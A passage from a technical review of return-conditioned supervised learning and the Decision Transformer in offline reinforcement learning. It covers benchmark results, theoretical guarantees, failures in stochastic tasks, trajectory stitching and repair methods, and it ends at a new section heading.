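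This left tasks with rewards only at the end as the Decision Transformer's best case, but Bhargava and colleagues' main comparison on such tasks was with a clone trained on all the data, good and bad. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) followed the same set-up and added a clone trained on only the best trajectories. A small network that cloned the top 10% averaged 78.2 on the D4RL datasets, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine. On two robot-arm tasks, a clone trained on the successful attempts succeeded 89% of the time and the Decision Transformer 86%. The clone had about half as many parameters and trained about three times as fast.

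Omori and colleagues' explanation is that if the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every step of a trajectory. It can then only label the whole trajectory as good or bad, which filtering also does.

The clone's three-point lead is good evidence that the Decision Transformer isn't much better, but only weak evidence that the clone is better, because scores in these experiments typically vary by about six points between training runs. Omori and colleagues limit their conclusion to robots with directly measured states, so it doesn't cover the image-based games where filtering failed.

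The comparisons on the nine D4RL datasets now look like this:

| Comparison | Rewards | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | every step | 74.7 | 63.9 (older data) | – |
| Kostrikov and colleagues | every step | 74.7 | 77.6 | 74.0 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | – |
| Bhargava and colleagues | only at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | – |
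| Omori and colleagues | only at the end | 75.4 | 40.8 | 78.2 |

### Variants from 2026

Researchers still build on the Decision Transformer, mostly to fix a particular weakness or apply it to new kinds of tasks. For instance, *DaCe-DT* (2026) uses adaptive prompts and corrected trajectories to adapt it to several dissimilar tasks at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the choice of target return and later fine-tuning with reinforcement learning among current research directions.

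Better ways of feeding in the target return have raised the Decision Transformer's scores. Wang and colleagues' version, which has no separate return tokens, averages 104.9 on the three medium-expert datasets, compared with 100.8 for the original. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already reached 104.3 on the same datasets by cloning only the best 10% of trajectories, so it is hard to tell from these datasets whether the new design does more than select good trajectories.

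Other work extends the model's memory. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) adds a layer that keeps adjusting some of its own weights while the agent acts, which lets it store information that has left the context window. In the test task, the agent sees a series of instructions, waits, and must then repeat them in order. The model could use information from up to 20 times further back than its window reached. It made no mistakes when each instruction came with a number that reappeared when it was time to repeat that instruction, but it made many when it got only a single signal to begin. All the training data came from a flawless hand-written policy, so the experiment tests memory and cannot show whether the model can outperform the policy that produced its data.

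Safety limits expose a more basic problem with asking for outcomes. Suppose each trajectory also has a cost, such as the number of collisions, and the user wants a high return with the cost below some limit. One could add a "cost-to-go" to the input and ask for a high return and a low cost, but Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is unreliable. Training teaches the network to match the requested cost, when the user only needs it to stay below the limit. The data may also contain very few trajectories that combine the requested return and cost. In their analysis, the bound on the gap between the requested and achieved results grows with 1/α, where α is the lowest probability, over starting states, that the recorded behaviour achieves the requested return and cost together. If α is one in a thousand, the bound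 is about 80 times looser than if it is one in ten.

Their remedy gives more weight to trajectories that balance return and cost well, and adds a cost penalty that adjusts automatically during training. It also uses a learned Q-function to steer the policy towards high returns, which brings back the value estimates that the Decision Transformer was designed to avoid. Bai and colleagues report a better trade-off between return and cost than earlier methods on a benchmark for safe offline learning, using one network for several cost limits.

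## When does conditioning on success pick the best action?

A benchmark score depends on the method, the quality of the data and how well the network was tuned. To isolate the method, Brandfonbrener and colleagues ask what return-conditioned supervised learning would do with unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly. Any failure that remains comes from the method, so further training will not remove it.

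### What the model computes

Training teaches the network how often each action $a$ occurred among the recorded steps with a given state $s$ and return $g$. Bayes' rule splits this share into parts that are easier to interpret:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}$$

β is the behaviour policy, so $\beta(a\mid s)$ is how often the recorded agents took action $a$ in state $s$. $P_\beta(g\mid s,a)$ is the chance that they went on to earn the return $g$ after taking it. The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the town, two of the three random walks through B turned towards D and one went straight to G. If the user asks for a return of −1 at B, the street to D gets 2/3 × 0 and the street to G gets 1/3 × 1. Dividing by their sum, 1/3, gives the street to G a probability of 1.

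An action that never appears in the data has a probability of zero, so Q-learning's problem of overestimating the value of such actions cannot arise in this ideal case. If two actions lead to the requested return equally often, the model chooses them in the same proportions as in the data.

The best action is the one with the highest average return. In the data, each action is followed by a distribution of returns. A Q-function gives the mean of that distribution, whereas conditioning uses only the probability of the requested return. An action can often earn that return and still have a very low mean, so conditioning picks good actions only when the probability of the requested return is a reliable guide to the mean.

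### A guarantee for predictable worlds

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that it is reliable when the world is almost free of chance. Their theorem covers tasks of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Write $f(s)$ for the return that the user requests in state $s$. The theorem has three conditions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state $s_1$, the recorded agents earned exactly the requested return with a probability of at least α.
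- Near-determinism: after any action in any state, one particular reward and next state follow, except with a probability of at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
- Consistent targets: the request falls by each reward received, so $f(s)=f(s')+r$. The Decision Transformer's acting loop does this by subtraction.

If all three hold, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)]-J(\pi_f)\;\le\;\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

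where $J(\pi_f)$ is the average return that the conditioned policy earns. The left side is therefore the shortfall between what the user asked for and what the agent delivers.

The bound shrinks quickly as ε falls, but grows quickly as α falls. For a task of 10 steps with a maximum return of 10, if the world deviates once in a thousand actions and a tenth of the recorded trajectories earned the target, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If only one trajectory in a hundred earned the target, the bound rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return.

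In a fully deterministic world, ε is zero, so the bound is zero too, however small α is. The agent then achieves the return the user asks for. The conditioned policy is optimal if the user asks for the best achievable return from each starting state and the data contain that return with any probability above zero. These conditions are still demanding, because the user has to know that return in advance and the data may lack it, as they lack −2 from A in the town. With a finite dataset, a tiny α matters again, and α can shrink exponentially with the length of the task.

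The proof shows where chance does its damage. Multiply the Bayes formula along a whole trajectory. The numerator at each step contains the chance of earning the target after the chosen action. In a deterministic world that action leads to one known reward and one known state, so this chance equals the chance of earning the reduced target from the next state, which is the denominator of the next step. (The state has to include whatever history the recorded agents were responding to.) The two cancel, and so do all the later pairs, leaving

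$$P(a_1,\dots,a_H\mid s_1)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\beta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\frac{\mathbf 1[g=f(s_1)]}{P_\beta(g=f(s_1)\mid s_1)}$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the sequence of actions earns the target and 0 otherwise. This is the behaviour policy restricted to the trajectories that earned the target, so the agent can't miss. Once an action can lead to several states, the terms no longer cancel exactly. Each of the $H$ steps adds an error of order ε, division by α magnifies it, and a miss can cost up to $H$ in return.

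### Counting on luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* shows how badly conditioning on success can fail, using a single choice among three actions. One action always returns 1, and the other two give random returns. The recorded agents chose all three equally often, and the user asks for a return of 1.

| Action | Share in the data | Chance of paying 1 | Share after asking for 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
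| Safe action | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Machine that sometimes pays 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −2.5 |
| Other machine | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | – |

The conditioned policy averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, when it could have had 1 every time. A machine that pays 1 on half of its plays and averages −2.5 must lose 6 on average on the other half, but the model would choose it just as often if that loss were 600. More data would only let the network estimate the wrong share more precisely.

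The request in this example was sensible, since 1 is the best average return available. Asking for the highest return in the data can do more harm. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares an action that always gives a reward of 10 with one that has a 1% chance of giving 100 and otherwise gives nothing. An agent asked for 100 always chooses the gamble and averages 1. If the recorded agents had picked the two actions equally often, they would have averaged 5.5, so plain behaviour cloning would have done much better. A request for 10 would have solved the problem, but to choose it, the user would need to know which returns an agent can earn reliably, and the return labels don't distinguish these from lucky ones.

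Cloning only the best trajectories, which did well in the robot comparisons, has the same weakness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for it, except that α is now the chance of reaching the cut-off. In the example with the 1% gamble, a filter strict enough to keep only returns of 100 would keep only the trajectories in which the gamble paid off.

The same optimism appears in an older theory that treats control as probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the method. Each step has a yes/no variable that is true with probability $\exp(r)$, where the reward $r$ is zero or less, and the method infers the actions by assuming that all these variables are true. In a deterministic world, this makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its total reward. In a stochastic world, where chance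 affects the next state, the value of an action becomes $r+\log\mathbb{E}[\exp V(s')]$ instead of $r+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. If the next state is worth 0 or −10 with equal probability, the true average is −5, but the inferred value is about −0.7. The method in effect assumes that the agent can influence which of the two states occurs. Levine corrects this by holding the world's transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy change. This restores the ordinary average, which again requires dynamic programming.

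### When success is a yes or a no

Conditioning is much safer if a trajectory can only succeed or fail. With a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an action's average return is simply its chance of success, so the height of the distribution at 1 and its mean are the same number. The Bayes formula becomes

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]$$

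where $Q$ and $V$ are the success rates of the recorded agents after an action and from a state. Suppose an agent takes one action from the new policy and then follows the old one. Its chance of success is

$$\sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\frac{Q(s,a)^2}{V(s)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{\mathbb{E}[Q]}=\mathbb{E}[Q]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathbb{E}[Q]}$$

A variance is never negative, so this is at least as high as the old success rate, $\mathbb{E}[Q]$. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the gain is at least as large when the agent uses the new policy at every step, even in a stochastic world, so exact conditioning on success can't make a policy worse.

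However, conditioning on success may barely improve the policy. Russo considers two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, which the recorded agents chose equally often. Conditioning on success selects them with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. That closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Anyone who estimated the two success rates from enough data would choose the better action every time.

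Rare good actions are a harder case. Since $Q$ is at most 1, conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/V$, so agents that succeed half of the time can at most double their use of any action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which the better action succeeds with probability 1 − ε but the recorded agents chose it with probability only ε. The other action succeeds with probability ε, and they chose it with probability 1 − ε. With ε at 1%, the recorded agents succeed about 2% of the time. After conditioning, the policy chooses each action half of the time and succeeds half of the time. This is a 25-fold improvement, but always taking the better action would succeed 99% of the time. No other target helps, because the only other return in the data is 0. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that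 repeating the update eventually reaches the best policy among the actions that the first policy took. However, each round needs the success rates of the newest policy, which a fixed record doesn't directly supply.

This makes the gambling example less surprising. An agent that chose the safe action and the machine that sometimes pays 1 equally often would average −0.75. Conditioning raises this to −0.17, which is better than the data but still far short of the best action. Conditioning does worse on the 1% gamble because there are three possible returns (0, 10 and 100), and conditioning on the highest ignores the difference between a certain 10 and nothing.

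Russo also identifies the problem that success conditioning solves. Of all policies within a certain distance of the old one, it finds the policy with the largest gain, to a first approximation. The distance is the χ² divergence, which at a single state is

$$\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\beta(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V(s)^2}$$

It grows quickly when a policy takes up actions that were rare in the data, which is why the method avoids large shifts toward them. The right-hand side is also the relative gain from the one-step calculation above, so the size of the policy change exactly equals the relative improvement. For the two nearly equal actions, both are 0.0001. Developers can therefore check for improvement without running the new policy, by comparing the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to actions at states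 along the successful trajectories. If these hardly differ, conditioning has achieved little.

Many tasks have graded returns instead of a plain success or failure. The guarantee still holds if we rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and label each trajectory a success with probability equal to its return. More commonly, a trajectory counts as a success if its return exceeds a threshold, which can bring back the luck problem. Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines that the original policy plays equally often. Ninety-nine have payoffs that average 0.5 but tend to fall near 0 or 1, and one reliably pays about 0.9. A moderately high threshold picks out the reliable machine better than the probabilistic labels do, because most plays of the other machines fall below it. A very high threshold selects the volatile machines instead, and the resulting policy does worse than the original.

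### Taking the luck out of the label

The 2022 repairs keep the supervised training but change what the policy conditions on, so that the label reflects the agent's choices and not its luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* proposes a method called ESPER, which works in three stages:

1. Sort the recorded trajectories into clusters. A second network tries to predict each next state from the current state, the action and the cluster, and training pushes the clusters towards ones that give it no help.
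2. Replace each trajectory's return with the average return of its cluster.
3. Train the policy to predict actions from the state and this average, then ask for a high average.

If winning and losing at a gambling machine lead to different next states, a cluster containing only the wins would reveal the result. Wins and losses on the same machine must therefore share a cluster, and both get the label −2.5. A request for a return of 1 now matches only the safe action.

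*You Can't Count on Luck* tests this on 2048, a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after each move. ESPER scored 0.81, conservative Q-learning 0.70 and ordinary return conditioning 0.57. So a prediction-based method can beat a value-based one even in a game of chance, when its labels are average returns.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, object that methods that use these averages add complexity and work only where a network can learn the world's transitions adequately, which is often not the case in traffic. Yang and colleagues point out that ESPER accounts for chance in the next state but not in the reward. They add that two clusters with the same average return get the same label even if they contain very different behaviour, so the policy may blend incompatible plans.

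Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, drops the return as a label altogether. A network summarises the future of each trajectory in a learned variable $z$, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history and $z$. Two constraints keep luck out of the summary:

$$I(r_t;z\mid h_t,a_t)=0,\qquad I(s_{t+1};z\mid h_t,a_t)=0$$

Here $h_t$ is everything up to and including the current state, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The variable $z$ may carry information about what the agent will do, but none about how the world will happen to respond. To act, the system samples many values of $z$, estimates the average return for each and gives the policy the value with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the return the policy will earn if the constraints hold exactly, the networks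 fit perfectly and the world behaves as it did in the data. The two are equal because a trajectory is then as likely when the policy acts on $z$ as it was among the recorded trajectories with that $z$.

Dichotomy of Control tests its method on the example with the rare good action, varying how often that action appears in the data. With 1,000 recorded choices, the method came close to the best possible result at every frequency, while return conditioning and cloning the successes split their choices evenly. In FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent sometimes slips sideways, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control when 30% of the recorded actions were random. When 70% were random, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well.

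This method needs several additional parts, including a network that proposes values of $z$, another that estimates their returns and a training term to enforce the constraints. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it still can't stitch trajectories together. In practice the constraints also hold only approximately, so what the proof guarantees may not hold for a trained system.

Li and colleagues use a simpler method for driving. They estimate how much each new state changes the forecast of the return, and treat moments with a large change as uncertain. When little is uncertain, the model conditions on the rewards up to the next uncertain moment; otherwise it ignores returns and imitates the recorded driver. In the driving simulator CARLA, the method scored 5.2 points above strong alternatives in familiar scenarios and 6.5 points above them in new ones. It requires good drivers to imitate,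 and assumes that a journey divides into short tasks with little effect on one another.

Other repairs go back to value functions. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues) uses dynamic programming to compute how much better an action is than the policy's average, and conditions on that instead of the return. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) also uses a learned value estimate. Apart from the driving method's fallback to imitation, all of these repairs have to estimate an average over outcomes, a step that return conditioning had seemed to avoid.

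### Which language tasks involve luck?

When a language model writes without outside input, its environment is deterministic, because it only appends each token to the text. The model may choose its tokens at random, but that randomness is part of the policy. Russo uses language generation as the standard case in which a success-conditioned policy reproduces the successful trajectories exactly, because their success did not depend on chance events in the environment. Writing a mathematical proof or a program that must pass a fixed set of tests fits this description, as long as the model does all the writing.

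Conditioning on success can pick the wrong action in a conversation, because the same message can please one customer and annoy the next. *You Can't Count on Luck* lists conversation as an example of a stochastic task, along with driving and acting in unfamiliar environments. Suppose a company labels its support chats with a return that falls with every message and falls further if the customer has to call back. The chats with the highest return will include many in which the adviser immediately guessed the fault and happened to be right. A model that conditions on that return will guess too, because the condition leaves out the chats in which guessing failed. A yes-or-no label for whether the adviser solved the problem would be safer, though the improvement might be small.

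Conditioning on success can also fail in unfamiliar environments, because a hidden fact has the same effect as chance. A password doesn't change between attempts, but someone who doesn't know it can only get it right on the first try by luck. In recorded logins, the successful attempts contain correct passwords typed by people who knew them. Conditioning on success therefore leads a model to type a password without asking for it, but can't supply the right one for an account the model has never seen.

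## Can a predictor do better than the agents in its data?

Even in a deterministic world, exact return conditioning only reproduces recorded trajectories, so it can beat the average agent in the data but never the best trajectory. To beat the best trajectory, a model has to produce behavior that no single recorded trajectory contains in full.

A predictor might outperform the agents in its data by joining parts of different trajectories, by averaging out the mistakes of many agents, or by continuing the progress of an agent that was still learning when its record ended. Each method needs a different kind of data, and success with one is not evidence that the others work.

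### Joining parts of different trajectories

Imagine a building with a front door, a side door and a hall. At the front door a visitor can enter the hall or turn away. In the hall, a visitor can take a prize worth 1 or leave with nothing. The data come from two groups of visitors:

| Starting point | First move | In the hall | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front door (half of this group) | enter | leave | 0 |
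| Front door (the other half) | turn away | – | 0 |
| Side door | enter | take the prize | 1 |

This example adapts a three-state one from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, replacing the abstract states with places. A new visitor at the front door should enter and take the prize. The data contain both moves, but nobody who started at the front door took the prize, so a learner has to stitch together moves from different visitors.

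Dynamic programming does this easily. Taking the prize is worth 1, so being in the hall is worth 1, which makes entering worth 1 and turning away worth 0. The calculation handles each step separately, so it doesn't matter that the people who took the prize came in by another door.

Return conditioning fails here because every recorded return from the front door is 0. A target return of 1 therefore matches no data, and a target of 0 matches both moves equally. If the visitor enters, the target is still 0, because no reward has arrived, and everyone who earned 0 in the hall left without the prize. Raising the target to 1 in the hall would help a model whose input is only the current state, although half of the visitors would already have turned away. It wouldn't help a Decision Transformer, whose input also includes the history, because nobody who came through the front door earned 1. More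 data from the same two groups wouldn't change these proportions.

Sometimes the good trajectory can occur in the data but is too rare to find. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task of $H$ steps that begins with a choice between two branches. In the better branch, the right action pays 1 per step, but the recorded agents take it only 10% of the time. In the worse branch it pays 0.5, and they take it half of the time. One wrong action ends the run of rewards. A return of $k$ therefore takes $k$ right actions in the better branch and $2k$ in the worse one, with probabilities that shrink as

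$$0.1^k \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5^{2k}=0.25^k$$

Asking for any whole-number return from 1 to $H/2$ makes the worse branch more likely. Only a higher request selects the better branch, and the recorded agents earn a return that high with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$. For a 20-step task, the data would need roughly ten billion trajectories to include one with such a return. Dynamic programming needs only examples of the individual steps, and four states with two actions each give eight kinds of step.

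The same thing happened in a simulation where a point moves around a plane. The recorded behaviour was a random walk, and the reward was 1 inside a goal region and −1 in a ring around it. A walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare or absent, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to achieve one. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though not as well as implicit Q-learning.

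Researchers use "stitching" for two abilities, which *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare et al., 2024) separates. The first is finding rare good paths, which eventually gets easier with more data. The second is connecting states that never occur in the same trajectory. More data doesn't help with this, and the paper treats it as combinatorial generalisation, meaning that the model has to handle a new combination of familiar parts.

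### Do networks stitch anyway?

All this assumes that the model reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly, but a neural network also generalises, so it might learn to combine parts of different trajectories by itself. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on two datasets for the moving point, with a wall added. In "stitch-easy", trajectories from the starting area all go upwards and miss the goal, while others start on the left and reach it. The small RvS network, which sees only the current state, did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it also sees the history, which matched the trajectories that continue upwards.

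"Stitch-hard" adds trajectories that go right from the starting area. RvS failed on this dataset too, doing no better than a policy cloned from the best trajectories. Its earlier success probably had little to do with the requested return. Without the added trajectories, there was only one usual way to leave the starting area, and following it happened to lead to states from which trajectories in the data reached the goal.

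Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, ran a more direct test on a Hopper dataset. They removed the best trajectories, a larger share each time, and compared each trained agent with the best trajectory left. Once some of the data had been removed, CQL generally did better than that trajectory, but the Decision Transformer did not.

Ghugare and colleagues tested whether scale would solve the problem. They mostly gave the model a goal to reach instead of a return. In training, each step's goal is a later state in the same trajectory, so no state is paired with a goal from a different trajectory. They found that most of the start–goal pairs tested in the standard D4RL mazes occur together in the training data, so a good score there doesn't demonstrate stitching. In their own mazes, where each recorded policy stayed within one region and the test routes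 crossed between regions, both RvS and the Decision Transformer struggled. Training the Decision Transformer on ten times as much data (10 million steps) barely helped, and adding layers made no difference.

This is good evidence that more of the same data won't produce stitching. It is weaker evidence about scale in general, because the extra data came from policies that still kept to their own regions. The theoretical argument is that supervised learning offers no guarantee for the new pairs, which doesn't rule out that a network could learn to handle them. These experiments also don't cover models trained on a great variety of tasks, where predicting well requires recombining familiar parts.

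Their remedy is to put the missing pairs into the training data:

1. Take a recorded step and its goal.
2. Find a state near that goal in another trajectory.
3. Replace the goal with a state that comes later in that other trajectory.
4. Train the model to take the original action for the new goal.

In the building example, the step from the front door into the hall would get the prize as an additional goal label, because both groups pass through the hall. The change improved RvS on five of six mazes. It also worked on most tasks with camera images, including one where each recorded policy collected only one of two keys and the test required both.

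Relying on nearness is a weakness because two places on opposite sides of a wall can be close together without being connected. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that a Decision Transformer trained this way could reach distant goals but often produced paths that ran through walls.

### Do the repairs bring dynamic programming back?

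Dynamic programming stitches easily, but there are reasons to avoid it. One is that it can overestimate the value of actions, as the first section described. Another is that Q-learning repeatedly replaces its estimates with new ones, so the network has to be able to represent the intermediate estimates as well as the final answer. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) constructs tasks in which the final Q-function is simple but the rewards are irregular. If the estimates start at zero, the first update is just the rewards, and to represent them the network needs a hidden layer that grows in proportion to the number of states. A return-conditioned network can represent the best policy with a fixed number of units, however many states there are, but it still needs optimal trajectories in its data, a limitation that the repairs try to address.

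**Relabelling with learned values.** The Q-learning Decision Transformer brings dynamic programming back openly. Yamagata and colleagues first train CQL, then rewrite the returns-to-go from the end of each trajectory backwards:

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\; \hat V(s_t)\big)$$

Here $\hat V(s_t)$ is the learned value of the state at step $t$. In the building, a visitor who entered by the front door and left had a return of 0. The hall has a learned value of 1, so the label for entering becomes 1, while the label for leaving stays at 0. A Decision Transformer trained on these labels can now achieve a return of 1 from the front door when asked for it.

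CQL is designed to underestimate values, so in principle the rule raises a label only when the data support a higher return. On the largest maze with a reward only at the goal, the Decision Transformer scored 2.3, the relabelled version 31.0 and CQL 49.6. Part of the remaining gap arose because CQL discounted later rewards and the returns-to-go did not. Discounting both raised the relabelled version's score to 62.0. CQL's errors also carry over to the labels. In one Walker dataset with all reward moved to the end of the episode, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and the relabelled version scored 29.6, compared with 51.6 for the ordinary Decision Transformer.

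**Asking for the best recorded return.** *Elastic Decision Transformer* drops older history when it predicts a higher return from a shorter one. It estimates the highest return in the data by a regression that penalises underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates. That return always belongs to some recorded trajectory, and the method does not use dynamic programming to pass it back to earlier states. The average score rose only from 58.4 to 59.6 on the "medium" robot datasets, but from 46.7 to 67.2 on the more mixed "medium-replay" datasets.

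Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, develop a theory around a similar idea. At every step, their method, R²CSL, sets the target to the best return recorded from the current state, instead of subtracting each reward received from the previous target. They prove that in a deterministic environment this does at least as well as any ordinary target.

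But neither method fully solves the building problem. In the hall, both would correctly estimate that a return of 1 is available, though the Elastic Decision Transformer would do so by discarding the record of which door the visitor used. At the front door, every recorded return is still 0, so half of the visitors turn away. These methods can switch to a better trajectory once they reach it, but they don't steer toward one. R²CSL's demonstration of stitching resembles stitch-easy because every trajectory from the harder starting point goes the right way at first.

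On the robot datasets, most of R²CSL's gain over RvS seems to come from not having to choose a target, which is useful but isn't stitching. R²CSL with the small RvS network averaged 66.9 over nine datasets, compared with 58.2 for RvS with its best single target setting. Picking the best of the three tested settings for each dataset raises RvS's average to 65.2.

The method used to estimate the "best recorded return" also matters. Suppose 2% of trajectories from a state return 1 and the rest return 0. With the same 99-to-1 weighting, the Elastic Decision Transformer's lopsided regression gives about 0.67, a return that no trajectory achieved. Liu and colleagues prefer a quantile, the value that a chosen share of the returns do not exceed. The 99% quantile here is 1.

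An extension of R²CSL does solve the building. It relabels the data in repeated passes:

$$\tilde g^{\,k}_h=\max\big\{\,r_h+f^\star_{k-1}(s_{h+1}),\;\; r_h+\tilde g^{\,k}_{h+1}\big\}$$

where $f^\star_{k-1}(s_{h+1})$ is the best label at the next state after the previous pass. One pass gives entering by the front door a label of 1. In a deterministic task of $H$ steps, $H-1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass relies only on labels that already exist. The distinction seems thin. Value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, also computes each round of values from the previous round, and in both cases the best later value moves back one step at a time.

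Lei and colleagues condition on an estimated Q-value instead of a return. They fit a generative network directly to the outcomes that followed each recorded action, then condition it on the highest value the data support. Their method doesn't use bootstrapping, the practice of updating one estimate from another that makes Q-learning unstable.

It is less clear why the method should stitch. The paper's motivating example has the same structure as the building example, and the paper gives the first correct move a one-half chance of reaching the goal. That is right for someone who enters and then behaves like the average visitor in the hall. But the paper describes training the estimator on goals reached later in the same trajectory, and no trajectory contains both the start and the goal, so an exact estimate would be 0. Any stitching must come from how the network generalises, so the case for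 the method must rest on its results.

Zhou and colleagues learn a model of the world and a clone of the recorded behaviour. They let the clone act in the model, keep only the simulated trajectories that beat the best recorded return, and train a return-conditioned policy on these. In the building example, the clone's actions don't depend on which door a visitor used, so some simulated visitors would enter by the front door and then take the prize.

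The method stitches trajectories together without dynamic programming, since it doesn't pass value backwards. In a maze where the best recorded trajectory scored 71.8, it averaged 91.5 and the Decision Transformer averaged 57.2. In another task, a robot arm has to pick up an object and then place it in a tray, but the two halves were recorded separately. The method succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 22% for CQL and 0% for the Decision Transformer.

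This approach requires more computation instead of more data. The clone still has to produce the good trajectory by chance, and in the two-branch task it would take the right action in the better branch only 10% of the time, so a 20-step task would need billions of simulations. When outcomes are random, keeping only the simulations with the highest returns also selects the luckiest ones. Zhou and colleagues leave stochastic worlds as an open problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their target policy can be far from the best in such worlds.

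Results on the AntMaze robot tasks show how much dynamic programming still contributes. These are averages over two datasets for each size of maze, from the comparison by Lei and colleagues:

| Method | Dynamic programming? | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | yes | 81.8 | 81.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL | yes | 74.3 | 75.8 | 35.6 |
| Decision Transformer | no | 62.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
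| Elastic Decision Transformer | no | 63.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | no | 73.7 | 50.4 | 34.2 |

The scores are the best that each method reached, which makes all the methods look better than they are. Even so, dropping history does not help on the larger mazes. R²CSL also struggles, scoring below 4 on the medium mazes. When Liu and colleagues add a learned Q-function, its score rises to about 50 on the one medium maze they retest. The method of Lei and colleagues does better, roughly matching CQL on the large mazes without any bootstrapping, but it remains well behind implicit Q-learning.

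### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also outperform the people it imitates when its data contains no rewards. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on chess game transcripts and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. One model, trained on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, played at a level of about 1,500.

The effect depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. If $\bar p(a\mid s)$ is the probability the model learned for move $a$ in position $s$, then sampling at temperature $T$ uses

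$$p_T(a\mid s)=\frac{\bar p(a\mid s)^{1/T}}{\sum_{a'}\bar p(a'\mid s)^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the model samples moves as often as the players made them. As $T$ approaches zero, it always picks the most common move.

Suppose that the data contain equal numbers of moves from $n$ players in the same positions, and that the model learns their average, $\bar p=\frac1n\sum_i p_i$. If each move has a fixed quality $r(s,a)$, the model's average quality at $T=1$ is

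$$\sum_a \bar p(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a p_i(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

which is the average of the players' own results. An average can't exceed its largest member, so over any set of positions the model does no better than the best player.

Lowering the temperature makes the model favour the most common move among its players instead of imitating their average. Suppose three players face three positions, and each blunders in a different position and finds the best move in the other two. Every player is right two thirds of the time, and so is the model at $T=1$. But two of the three players choose the best move in each position, so a model that always picks the most common move is right every time. If all three blundered in the same position, the model would blunder there too. The method therefore works only if the players make different mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues suggest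 that a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them because their mistakes did not differ enough.

The vote can help even with a single inconsistent player. If the player plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among ten worse ones, each worse move has a probability of 6%. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which raises the best move's probability to about 82%.

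A low temperature suppresses good moves that most players miss, so it hinders a search for rare good actions. The model may also infer from the earlier moves of a game how strong the player is and what mistakes that player tends to make. The better it does this, the more closely it imitates one kind of player, and the fewer independent opinions it averages.

Favoring the most common action at each step isn't stitching either. In the building example, a low temperature could lead the model to take the prize in the hall if most recorded visitors there did. But at the front door, half the visitors entered and half didn't, so a low temperature wouldn't make the model more likely to enter.

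### Continuing a learning curve

So far, either the agents had a fixed level of skill or the model was given too little of their history for a change in skill to matter. When a record covers an agent's whole training, the model also has to predict how the agent changes its behaviour after it receives rewards.

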